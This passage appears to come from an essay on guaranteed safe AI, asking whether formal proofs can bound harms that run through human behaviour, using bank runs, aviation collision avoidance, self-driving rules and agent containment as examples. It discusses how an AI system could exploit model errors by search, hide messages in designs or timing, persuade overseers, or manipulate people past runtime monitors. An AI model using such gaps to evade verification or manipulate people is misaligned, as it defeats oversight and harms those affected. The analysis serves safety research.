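The larger errors matter more for a guarantee. If GPT-6 Astra's errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 0.053 would imply a mean squared error of about 0.006. The actual figure is more than three times as large. Vivalt reports that a few papers with very poor forecasts account for much of the squared error. Some of it is sampling noise in the studies, but correcting for that noise where the data allow still leaves a mean squared error of 0.015. A few dozen studies are enough to test an 80 percent range, but testing a range that should fail only once in a thousand cases would take thousands of independent studies.

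Other tests show where the poor forecasts may come from. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Bank runs probably depend heavily on interactions. For example, a rumor that has little effect on an ordinary day may cause many withdrawals when there is already a queue outside the branch.

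Simulated people can also be too similar to one another. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with AI "twins", each meant to imitate one person. In one test, 71.5 percent of the people gave the recommended answer, compared with 99.8 percent of the twins. A bank that relied on such twins would miss most of the unusual customers who join the queue first.

More data should reduce some of these errors. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. On studies left out of the training data, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26 percent better than before the training, but this average improvement does not put a limit on the worst error.

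Persuasion is the closest of these subjects to manipulation, and researchers have measured it on a large scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 people and 19 language models on 707 political issues. When a model combined the most persuasive methods, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by an average of 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

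Additional training also made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. A limit measured on one version of a system may therefore not hold for the next, even if the people haven't changed. These figures are averages of what people said they believed, so they don't show how many people would move their savings after such a conversation, or how strongly the most susceptible person would react.

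### Two banks with the same average

A guarantee for the bank also depends on whether depositors act separately or together. Suppose each of the 1,000 depositors independently withdraws with probability 0.2 on the day the AI system sends a message. The expected number of withdrawals is 200, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6.

The limit of 300 is almost eight standard deviations above the average. The probability of exceeding it is about two in 100 trillion.

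Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the message sets off a panic that everyone shares. In a panic each depositor withdraws with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.168. The overall probability for each depositor is still

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.168 ≈ 0.2.

In a panic about 800 people withdraw and the bank fails almost certainly. Without one, about 168 withdraw and it almost certainly survives.

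| | Independent depositors | Shared panic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given depositor withdraws | 20% | 20% |
| Expected withdrawals | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of more than 300 withdrawals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5% |

A test that scores predictions for one depositor at a time cannot distinguish these banks, because they differ in how depositors' decisions are correlated. In the second bank, the correlation between any two depositors' decisions is only about 0.12. Watching the whole bank would eventually reveal the difference, but 20 test messages would pass without a panic about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

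Panics spread partly because people act on what they expect others to do, and language models vary in how well they predict such expectations. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested how well four models predict people's perceptions, in 125 countries, of others' willingness to act on climate change. The average error ranged from about 5 percentage points for the best model to about 15 for the worst.

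Ammann defends guaranteed safe AI but considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out reliably, as the law of large numbers describes. Under that law, the average of many independent events settles close to its expected value. Electricity demand is a good example, because unusual use by one household makes little difference to a national grid. But households sometimes act together, and British grid operators have long planned for the surge in demand when a popular television program ends and millions of people switch on their kettles.

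Her criterion seems right, but a large population is not enough to meet it. If the first bank had a million depositors and failed when 30 percent withdrew, its chance of failure would be too small to matter. The second bank's chance would still be 5 percent, because the additional depositors would join the same panic. Someone therefore has to show that nothing causes the depositors to withdraw together. This is especially difficult when an AI system writes to all of them at once, because its message can cause them to do so.

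### What happens when an AI system searches

A model of human behavior is usually tested on cases chosen without regard to its errors. When an AI system consults the model before acting, its choices depend on the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, so the model's errors on the chosen actions can be much larger than its average error in tests.

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 messages, each of which would actually cause 100 withdrawals. The model's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. To be safe, the system sends the message with the lowest forecast. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations below zero, so the forecast for the chosen message will be around

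100 − 3.24 × 20 ≈ 35.

The model's error averages close to zero over all the drafts but is about 65 withdrawals for the message that people receive. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It can occur without hostile intent, as it does here, where the system is trying to keep withdrawals low.

A system trying to cause a bank run has more to gain from the model's mistakes. It can search for messages that the model wrongly predicts will be harmless, much as manipulative plans could go undetected by the learned network N. Liu and Ding's experiment suggests where it might look. When instructed to choose J every time, Centaur still predicted choices close to the original ones, although real participants would presumably have behaved very differently. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the model behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to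 an experiment. The model's error may be large after each such change, and a system can find these changes by search without understanding why they work.

Two precautions would help. The verifier could reject any message whose forecast is very uncertain, and Vivalt's results suggest that language models can often identify difficult forecasts. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learning methods tend to be "confidently incorrect in novel situations", and a search is likely to produce novel situations. The bank could also try the chosen message on 50 customers before sending it to everyone. This would correct the forecast of 35, because the trial would be independent of the errors that led the system to choose the message. But it might not reveal a panic that starts only when hundreds of people receive the message at once.

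### When people respond to the rule or the forecast

The calculations so far assume that depositors' behavior stays the same while someone models it. Economists have known for decades that this assumption can fail. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern in people's behavior may disappear when a government bases a policy on it. In simplified form, a model predicts an outcome y from a policy action x:

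y = F(x, θ).

Here θ stands for numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people respond. But people respond partly according to the policy they expect. So θ is a function θ(λ) of the rule λ that the government follows, and a new rule changes the numbers that the forecast treats as fixed.

Lucas's best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment, in percent, is

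u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where π is the inflation rate and πᵉ is the rate people expect. If people expect 2 percent and inflation turns out to be 4 percent, unemployment is 4 percent. Past data would suggest that a government can keep unemployment at 4 percent by keeping inflation at 4 percent. But once people notice the policy, they expect 4 percent inflation, the term in brackets becomes zero, and unemployment returns to 5 percent.

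A safety rule for the bank's AI system could have the same effect. Suppose past records show that customers mostly ignore the bank's messages, and the new rule lets the system write only when something is urgent. Customers would soon learn that every message is urgent, so predictions based on the old records would greatly underestimate their response. Lucas proposed modeling people's underlying aims and expectations, which a change of policy should leave intact or alter predictably. That may well improve the model, but someone would still have to measure how wrong it could be about those aims and expectations.

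Forecasts can change behavior too. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this effect a general mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), where θ now stands for the settings of the forecasting model, so using a different model produces different data. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if no other settings fit the data it produces any better. In symbols, θ* minimizes

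E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*),

where z is an observed case, ℓ is the model's error on it, and E is the average.

Suppose the bank publishes a forecast f of the day's withdrawals, and the actual number is

W = 40 + 0.6f.

Suppose 40 people will withdraw their money from a bank for ordinary reasons, and each withdrawal the bank forecasts leads to another 0.6 withdrawals on average. If the bank forecasts 40 withdrawals, 64 people withdraw. If it updates the forecast to 64, about 78 withdraw. With further updates, the forecast settles at 100, where it is accurate, but 60 of those withdrawals happen only because the bank published the forecast. If the average were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the only accurate forecast would be 400, and the bank would fail.

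A forecast can be accurate without being safe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a model improves by fitting people's behavior better, from steering, in which it improves by changing that behavior. An AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts could score well by making people easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stability can be "a vacuous guarantee of performance" and gives an example where repeated retraining leads to the largest expected error.

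Social prediction is still possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can influence events and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also examines whether such forecasts are valuable, which is the right question to ask about safety. To use them in a guarantee, a verifier would need a limit on how strongly people react, such as the 0.6 in the example. That limit has to come from observation and could change in a crisis.

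Announcing a guarantee could also change behavior. Just as drivers become less careful when they get used to self-driving cars, depositors might stop questioning a bank's messages once they hear about the guarantee. The guarantee would then be based on customers who were more careful than the bank's current ones.

### Whether dangerous AI implies accurate models

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that reliably dangerous AI would show that accurate world models are possible. That argument is stronger now than it was in 2024. Vivalt found that more capable models tended to make better forecasts, and reports that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than people. Anyone who expects AI to become extremely persuasive should probably also expect it to become very good at predicting people.

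But a plan can succeed reliably without reliable predictions. Suppose each message an attacker sends has a 1 percent chance of starting a run, and the attacker has no idea which one will work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

An attacker who can watch each response and adjust the next message needs fewer attempts and does not have to predict the responses in advance. A verifier has to approve the messages before anyone responds, so it cannot rely on such adjustments.

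An AI system can also be dangerous even if its plans usually fail. A scheme with a 5 percent chance of causing a bank run will probably fail, but the bank still can't accept that risk. The argument applies only to AI systems whose plans almost always work, while a guarantee also has to cover accidents and systems whose plans often fail.

People may not be able to use even an accurate model of human behavior in a proof, because it may exist only inside the AI system whose behavior is in doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it "dubious to presuppose" a model of human behavior that is both understandable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Verification that relied on it would use one AI system that nobody can inspect to check another.

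Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, presumably no other method can ensure safety either. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks testing or training avoids the problem. But it is no reason to expect that the model can be built, so critics can accept it without changing their view of the guarantee.

Their more practical suggestion is to include the uncertainty in the model. For the second bank, an accurate model would include the 5 percent chance of panic, and the verifier would calculate a probability of about 5 percent that the bank fails. The bank could use that figure to decide whether to send the message, or to compare it with a calmer one. This guarantee would be far weaker than those engineers give for aircraft, and someone would still have to defend the 5 percent with evidence about panics, which are rare. Dalrymple and colleagues also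 propose dropping probabilities for human behavior and requiring the proof to hold for every response the model allows.

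## Whether a proof can cover every possible human response

A chess player who can force checkmate in three moves doesn't have to predict the opponent's replies, because every legal reply loses. Similarly, a verifier wouldn't have to predict what a bank's depositors will do if it knew which responses were possible and could check that the AI system stays safe under all of them.

### A set of behaviors in place of a forecast

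Let π be the AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs. Let h be a behavior profile, a description of how every person would respond to whatever the system does, and let H be the set of all profiles that the world model allows. The guarantee is then

for every h in H, P(harm | π, h) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this condition in a footnote. A single profile may still involve chance. In one member of H, for example, a certain depositor might withdraw with probability 0.2 after an urgent message. But nobody assigns probabilities to the profiles themselves, so the verifier can't dismiss any of them as unlikely.

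If each of 1,000 depositors either withdraws or doesn't after a message, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 302 digits. The verifier can cover them all by finding the worst combination, or something at least as bad, and checking only that.

A guarantee of this kind would avoid most of the problems with forecasts. A panic that everyone shares is one of the profiles it covers. An AI system that searches for the message people respond to worst gains nothing, because the proof already covers the worst response in H. If depositors change their habits when the bank adopts a new rule, the proof still holds as long as the new habits also belong to H. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people could also still understand such a model.

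The method depends on H containing what people actually do. Ammann explains that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete, so it may leave some true things unproved. The prediction "Between 100 and 400 people will withdraw tomorrow" can be sound but too imprecise to show whether a bank that fails if more than 300 people withdraw will survive.

H can also include uncertainty about the probabilities themselves by giving an event a range of probabilities instead of one. Mathematicians call this imprecise probability. Suppose the chance that a message sets off a panic is somewhere between 1 and 8 percent, and the bank always fails in a panic and never fails otherwise. Then the probability of failure is also between 1 and 8 percent, and any guarantee has to be based on the 8 percent figure. Ammann expects good world models to use ordinary probabilities for some quantities and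 make no commitment about others. The ARIA programme has funded researchers to build a modeling language that can express both.

### The worst case at the bank

Suppose first that H contains every possible response. In one profile, all 1,000 depositors withdraw whether the AI system sends a threat, a reassurance or nothing, so the bank fails with probability 1. The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is therefore 1, which guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 1. This guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but rules nothing out, because it is true of every bank, with or without an AI system.

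Measuring harm against what would have happened if the system had stayed silent does not solve the problem, because H also contains a profile in which nobody withdraws after silence and everybody withdraws after the words "Good morning". H contains a similar profile for every other message, so the verifier could approve only a policy of sending nothing.

Suppose that at most 200 depositors can respond to a message and that the rest never withdraw that day. W can't exceed 200, so the bank survives whatever the system writes. The proof takes one line, but it depends entirely on the psychological claim that no message a capable AI system could compose would frighten the other 800 people into withdrawing. Nobody has verified that claim. The result is also fragile, because the worst-case probability of failure jumps from 0 to 1 if 301 people can respond.

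A less extreme set might limit each person's probability of withdrawing to 0.25. How much this achieves depends on whether the depositors act separately.

| What H allows | Worst-case probability that more than 300 withdraw |
|---|---|
| Any response | 1 |
| At most 200 people respond | 0 |
| At most 301 people respond | 1 |
| Each person withdraws with probability at most 0.25, independently | about 0.00015 |
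| Each person withdraws with probability at most 0.25, with any connection between them | about 0.83 |

The last figure comes from a short argument. The expected number of withdrawals is at most 250. Every day on which the bank fails has at least 301 withdrawals, so

301 × P(W ≥ 301) ≤ 250,

which gives P(W ≥ 301) ≤ 250/301 ≈ 0.83. The depositors can actually reach this bound. If a randomly chosen group of 301 withdraws together on 83 percent of days and nobody withdraws on the others, each person's probability is still 0.25. So the guarantee in the fourth row rests almost wholly on independence, and a message that reaches everyone at once is exactly the sort of thing that destroys it.

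Records of earlier scares are the obvious evidence for a limit such as 200. Suppose a bank has records of 49 scares and sets the limit at the largest number of people who withdrew in any of them. If the next scare is of the same kind, each of the 50 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a 1/50, or 2 percent, chance of exceeding the limit. That risk is already high by engineering standards, and the calculation assumes that a message from a capable AI system will affect people in the same way as past rumors and headlines.

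The limit is much easier to defend if something other than psychology enforces it. Imagine a bank that pays out only over the counter, where three tellers each serve ten customers an hour for eight hours. It cannot process more than 240 withdrawals in a day, however frightened its customers are. H can then be stated without assuming anything about what people believe. W ≤ 300 would hold, although the people still in the queue at closing time might not agree that the system had kept them safe.

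### Pilots in a proof about collisions

Aviation has the best example of a formal proof that includes a person. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them, always by changing the rate of climb or descent. It is meant to keep other aircraft out of an imaginary cylinder around the plane, with a radius of 500 feet and extending 100 feet above and below.

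The advice comes from a table with more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead derived, for each piece of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid the other aircraft, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They compared these safe regions with the table and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem.

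Their pilot is nondeterministic. After an instruction to climb at a rate of at least r, the pilot has up to five seconds to begin. From then on, every flight path is allowed on which, at each moment,

v ≥ r or a ≥ g/4,

where v is the rate of climb, a is the upward acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot may pull up harder than this, or climb faster than instructed, at any time. H therefore contains infinitely many flight paths, and the proof holds for all of them. If the system later strengthens its advice, Jeannin and colleagues assume a faster response, within three seconds and at g/3 or more.

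Even a small widening of H can require much more warning. Suppose ACAS X instructs the pilot of an aircraft in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute because another aircraft is approaching at the same height. If the pilot flies level for the full five seconds and then does the minimum, the aircraft is 100 feet higher about 10.6 seconds after the instruction. But the model allows any vertical acceleration within the aircraft's limits during the delay, typically up to g/2 in either direction. If the pilot spends the five seconds accelerating downward at g/2, the aircraft takes about 45 seconds to get 100 feet above its starting height. The larger set therefore requires more than four times as much warning for the same advice.

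The first proofs required the other aircraft to keep a constant velocity. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, acknowledge that their restrictions on flight paths weaken the overall guarantee. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed much of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The paper proves that the first pilot always has a maneuver that avoids the collision, even if the second is confused and does the worst thing possible.

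Cleaveland and colleagues limit even the worst case by capping the other aircraft's vertical acceleration at a constant c, because no strategy can reliably escape a more maneuverable aircraft. This is a much better kind of assumption than the one about the 200 depositors, because it describes what an airframe can do, which engineers can measure without knowing anything about the other pilot's state of mind. The five-second rule for the first pilot is a psychological assumption, but the circumstances favor it. Pilots train for these instructions, which ask for a single simple action, and researchers can time their responses repeatedly in a simulator.

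In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues used a verified condition of this sort to independently evaluate the final version of ACAS X. The models are still used as test cases for new proof techniques. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses one of them and describes the earlier results as showing safety under assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

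### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

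Jeannin and colleagues attribute the accident to these conflicting orders. The accident shows what a departure from H looks like, though it doesn't refute their proof, which concerns a later system. A crew that descends after an instruction to climb has neither v ≥ r nor a ≥ g/4, so a proof built on that condition would not apply to the flight. The crew obeyed a controller, as pilots do on every ordinary flight, but a modeler who considered only the cockpit and its instruments could easily have left the controller out.

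Regulators responded by changing both the equipment and the international rules, which now require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system when it contradicts a controller. This makes the model's assumption more likely to be true. Regulators can also require pilots to train and can withdraw their licenses, whereas a bank has no comparable authority over how its customers read their messages.

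### Drivers and blame

Self-driving cars share the road with people who have had far less training. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a formal answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its simplest rule sets the gap that a self-driving car must keep behind another car. If the self-driving car travels at speed u and the car in front at speed v, the safe gap is

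d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the self-driving car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate before it responds, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest the driver in front might brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

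With both cars at 30 meters per second, a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 (all in meters per second squared), the gap is

30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 meters.

The rule covers every braking rate up to B, so it doesn't require predicting whether or why the driver in front will brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 114 meters, and a car following at 103 meters could hit it. A gap of 159 meters would be enough even if the front car stopped instantly, as it would on hitting a wall. In this situation an almost unrestricted H still gives a useful guarantee, because the car in front can't do anything worse than stop instantly.

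That changes as soon as there are cars alongside. On a crowded motorway, any neighboring driver could swerve into the self-driving car, and no policy except staying off the road would prevent it. As in the bank's first row, allowing every possible response makes the result vacuous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead guarantee that their car will never cause a collision, as judged by a formal set of rules about right of way, cutting in and safe distance, though it may still be involved in one.

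Proving blamelessness is a reasonable aim on the road, where the law already expects drivers to behave in certain ways. A similar proof for the bank would show that the AI system never causes a run with a message that a reasonable depositor would take calmly. But the verifier would need a definition of a reasonable depositor, and there is no equivalent of traffic law to provide one. Depositors would also lose just as much in a run if the AI system were blameless.

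### Shah's challenge

Ammann had said that the AI systems guaranteed safe AI is meant to handle include those that can model and exploit human psychology. Rohin Shah, who works on the technical AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, replied in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* that this was a great example of something he expected the approach not to handle. He asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. Shah describes himself as generally a fan of formal verification.

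Another participant proposed assuming that nobody can be psychologically harmed by fewer than N bits of hostile information, and then ensuring that the AI system always communicates less than that. On this assumption, an AI system might talk someone into something over a long conversation, but it can't do so with a single word.

The second half of the answer builds on an idea of Ammann's. She was concerned that a system could hide messages in its solutions, for instance in irrelevant details of an engineering design. She would require a proof that the solution is correct and another that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so it can communicate at most one bit. A weaker version allows several solutions but limits how much information the choice among them can carry. People would then use the system no more than N times.

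A simple inequality shows why a small budget might help. After N one-bit answers, there are 2ᴺ possible sequences. Even if the AI system always picks the most harmful sequence, the probability of harm can't exceed the sum over all of them, so

P(harm) ≤ 2ᴺ × (average probability of harm over all sequences).

If that average is one in a million, ten answers give a bound of about 0.1 percent, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 20 answers the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. An ordinary email contains far more than 20 bits, so this argument doesn't protect against a chatbot. ACAS X is safer by this measure because each message can carry only about four bits. It has 16 pieces of advice and a message that no action is needed.

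The proposal has a weakness that no choice of N can fix. Suppose the bank's customers ask a trusted AI system whether the bank is about to fail, and it answers yes. That one-bit answer could empty the bank within hours. An answer's effect depends on the question, on what people believe about the system and on who else hears it, and the number of bits measures none of these. One of the two possible answers to such a question causes a run almost every time, so the average in the inequality isn't one in a million.

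The participant who made the proposal listed further difficulties. A system could leak information through the time or energy it takes to answer, or pass a message to researchers who inspect its internal workings. A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, so different periods would need different limits. Like the figure of 200, these limits would be clear assumptions that make the proof easy, but there is no evidence yet for what their values should be.

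Another supporter of guaranteed safe AI suggested a stricter principle. Until researchers can align AI systems with human values, very capable ones should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. A system that designs a better battery would affect people only through the battery. To discourage hidden messages, training would penalize needlessly complicated designs. A critic replied that a system can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which makes an answer simpler. The critic also doubted that reducing any one simple quantity would reliably make a system safer, unless it were reduced so far that the system became useless.

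### How much work remains

Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is such an open domain. She defends something closer to a secure container, where a powerful and untrusted AI system works on well-defined problems and only answers that pass verification come out.

Shah had anticipated this reply. If the proposal means not building AI systems that can exploit psychology, he wanted its supporters to say so directly. If it means using them only for tasks where people can verify that an answer is both sound and unique, he asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover.

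Ammann has argued that more domains are suitable than people might think, including electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. Each application would be narrow, but one method could produce a great many of them. She has not estimated how many, and requiring each task to have exactly one correct answer probably makes the number much smaller. A grid operator can ask for the cheapest schedule that meets demand, which is unique given a rule for breaking ties, but there is no single correct way for a teacher to explain fractions. Medical advice, negotiation, management and most writing also lack a single correct answer, and in all of these fields the value of an answer depends largely on its effect on a person.

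Restricting AI systems to checkable answers may well be good policy, and it would prevent many chances for manipulation. But it does so by removing conversation, so the proof no longer establishes anything about how people respond to it. This is a substantial retreat for an approach that was meant to handle AI systems able to exploit human psychology. The guarantee would not cover a chatbot that someone deployed anyway.

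### Monitoring people while the system runs

If H might be wrong, a runtime monitor can at least detect when people depart from it, so that a more cautious system can take over. In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea but finds it odd in this context, since it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can feasibly build sound, non-vacuous over-approximations.

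Hatfield-Dodds's point about monitoring seems too strong. A guarantee has the form "if people behave as H allows, the system is safe", and a monitor checks whether people are behaving that way. An engineer can fully trust the proof and still want to know when its condition fails. The aviation proofs show that useful over-approximations exist under stated assumptions. But the Überlingen collision supports him in one respect, because even a carefully chosen set of pilot responses may leave out something that real crews do.

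Ammann describes one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be an AI system that nobody understands, is normally in control while a simple baseline controller stands by. The verifier checks that, over at least the next two steps, the situation stays recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. If the next steps would make the situation unrecoverable, the baseline controller takes over. Proofs that cover only a short period can therefore protect a long operation, and the verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. Similarly, developers could approve a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

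For an aircraft or a power grid, engineers can calculate which situations are recoverable. At the bank, the natural baseline is silence, and whether silence is enough depends on how withdrawals spread. Suppose each withdrawal leads on average to r more, as people see the queue or hear from friends. If w people have withdrawn because of the system's messages when it falls silent, the final total will average about

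w + rw + r²w + … = w/(1 − r).

If r is 0.6, the total stays at or below 300 only if the monitor acts by the 120th withdrawal. If r is 0.9, it has to act by the 30th. A monitor set to 120 would then act much too late, because 120 withdrawals would grow to 1,200, which is more than the number of depositors. Setting the monitor therefore requires knowing r before the crisis, and r depends on how people influence one another. Monitoring still needs a model of human behavior, though a less demanding one.

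A monitor can detect much of what people do, as long as their actions leave a record. The bank can count withdrawals, phone calls, complaints and closed accounts as they happen. Suppose the upper limit in the model for each customer's probability of withdrawing after a certain message is 10 percent, but the true probability is 20 percent. At the 10 percent limit, the first 100 recipients would make 10 withdrawals on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Twenty withdrawals would be more than three standard deviations above that average, which is a clear warning. This works only if the bank sends its messages in batches and waits for the response to each, because there is no later batch to stop once a message has gone to all 1,000 depositors.

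Much of what matters in manipulation leaves no such record. The monitor can't distinguish a frightened depositor who hasn't acted yet from a calm one. More seriously, people can be manipulated without doing anything the model excludes. If H allows up to 80 percent of customers to take the AI system's advice on where to put their savings, and 80 percent do, the monitor detects no violation. The number of transfers is the same whether those customers weighed good reasons or the system wore them down over months of friendly conversation.

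## Whether checks on hardware, access and casualties can replace social definitions

If a monitor can't detect manipulation, engineers might still block what a manipulative AI system needs to do damage. They could check a stand-in condition, which is a physical, digital or countable condition used in place of a social harm that is hard to define. For example, a laboratory can keep its freezer of viruses locked without a theory of bad intentions.

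Young argues that no specification of harm can be complete, and therefore proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, and no argument can prevent that. Young also proved that even a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of a rule is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weaker reason to prefer hardware, because the result concerns the hardest cases, and programs routinely solve large problems of the same type.

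Limits on force suit a robot arm because engineers can measure how hard a blow has to be to break a bone. But no level of force separates a frightening message from a reassuring one, so other substitutes for social definitions limit what an AI system can access or which of its commands a machine will carry out.

A stand-in condition C can fully replace the definition of a harm only if

C holds ⇒ the harm does not happen.

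The verifier proves a condition, C, that contains no social terms. Somebody still has to justify the claim that C rules out the social harm. This can be much easier than defining the harm formally, because people can sometimes see that a barrier blocks every route to a harm they couldn't define exactly. For example, a computer that is switched off can't manipulate anyone, however manipulation is defined. The claim is harder to justify for useful barriers, because they leave the computer on.

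### Synthesizers, chips and accounts

A DNA synthesizer builds molecules from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Suppose it runs only when the sequence carries a digital signature from an approved reviewer. Engineers could prove that the software never starts the chemistry without one. To extend the proof to the molecules, they would need a physical model of the machine that covers tampering and chemical errors. If the chemistry gets one letter in 1,000 wrong, only about 37 percent of the copies of a 1,000-letter sequence are perfect. The claim that the machine makes only approved sequences is then false, so the specification needs a limit on acceptable error. People still have to decide who may sign and find out whether the customer told the reviewer the truth.

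Location limits on computer chips have an unusually direct basis in physics. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Slow cables and busy processors only make the chip seem farther away, so nobody has to model them. This is a sound over-approximation that rests on a fundamental law, which is very close to what supporters of physics-based proofs want. It does assume that the key never leaves the chip, and defending that assumption takes a model of the hardware. It also locates only the chip. A user on another continent can send it work over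 the internet.

A chip with a time limit stops on a set date unless a regulator signs an extension. Tegmark and Omohundro propose AI systems with this kind of limit. Proving that the chip will stop requires a model of a clock or counter that nobody can reset. The proof can't show whether the regulator signed an extension after an honest assessment or because the AI system had persuaded the regulator's staff that they could not manage without it.

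Proof that an account belongs to a human relies mostly on cryptography. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which an issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. If the protocol is sound and the issuer checks applicants properly, the proof shows that whoever opened the account controls a valid credential, but not who writes the messages, since people can lend out their accounts or paste in text from an AI system.

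In each of these cases the verifier can confirm that a certain key produced a signature. It can't confirm that the key's holder had the authority to approve something, which is an institutional fact, or that nobody deceived the holder, which is a fact about a mind. The barrier may still make deception considerably less likely to succeed. An AI system with a false story about a research project could once have tried it on the sales staff of every DNA supplier. Now it has to convince one of a few trained reviewers, who can ask for references and take a week to answer.

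### A proof about every action an AI system can request

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the idea of a barrier to software. An AI agent usually acts through a framework, an ordinary program that carries out the agent's requests to open a file or run a tool. Moon and Varshney verify the framework and assume nothing about the agent, so their proof covers every request the agent might make, in any order. This is far more manageable than covering every response people might make, as a proof about depositors would have to do, because the framework accepts only the types of request its programmers listed.

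The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the framework's state s before a step, the action a that the AI system requests, the event e that the framework produces, and the state s′ afterwards. A refused request produces an event with no outside effect. The theorem has two premises:

- In an abstract model of the framework, the policy holds for every possible sequence of requests.
- Each step of a detailed model matches a step of the abstract one with the same request, in a way that preserves the policy.

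The abstract model covers the detailed one, just as the three-rule model covers the water tank, so the policy holds at every step of the detailed model, whatever the AI system requests.

To extend this from the models to the world, Moon and Varshney also assume that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the framework and appears in the model as an event. A bug in the operating system or a hardware attack such as Rowhammer could make this assumption false, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a separate layer that confines the program.

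The method was tested on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four types of action. The policy lets an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the proof checker confirmed each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. As with other software, proof is no longer the part that takes the most work.

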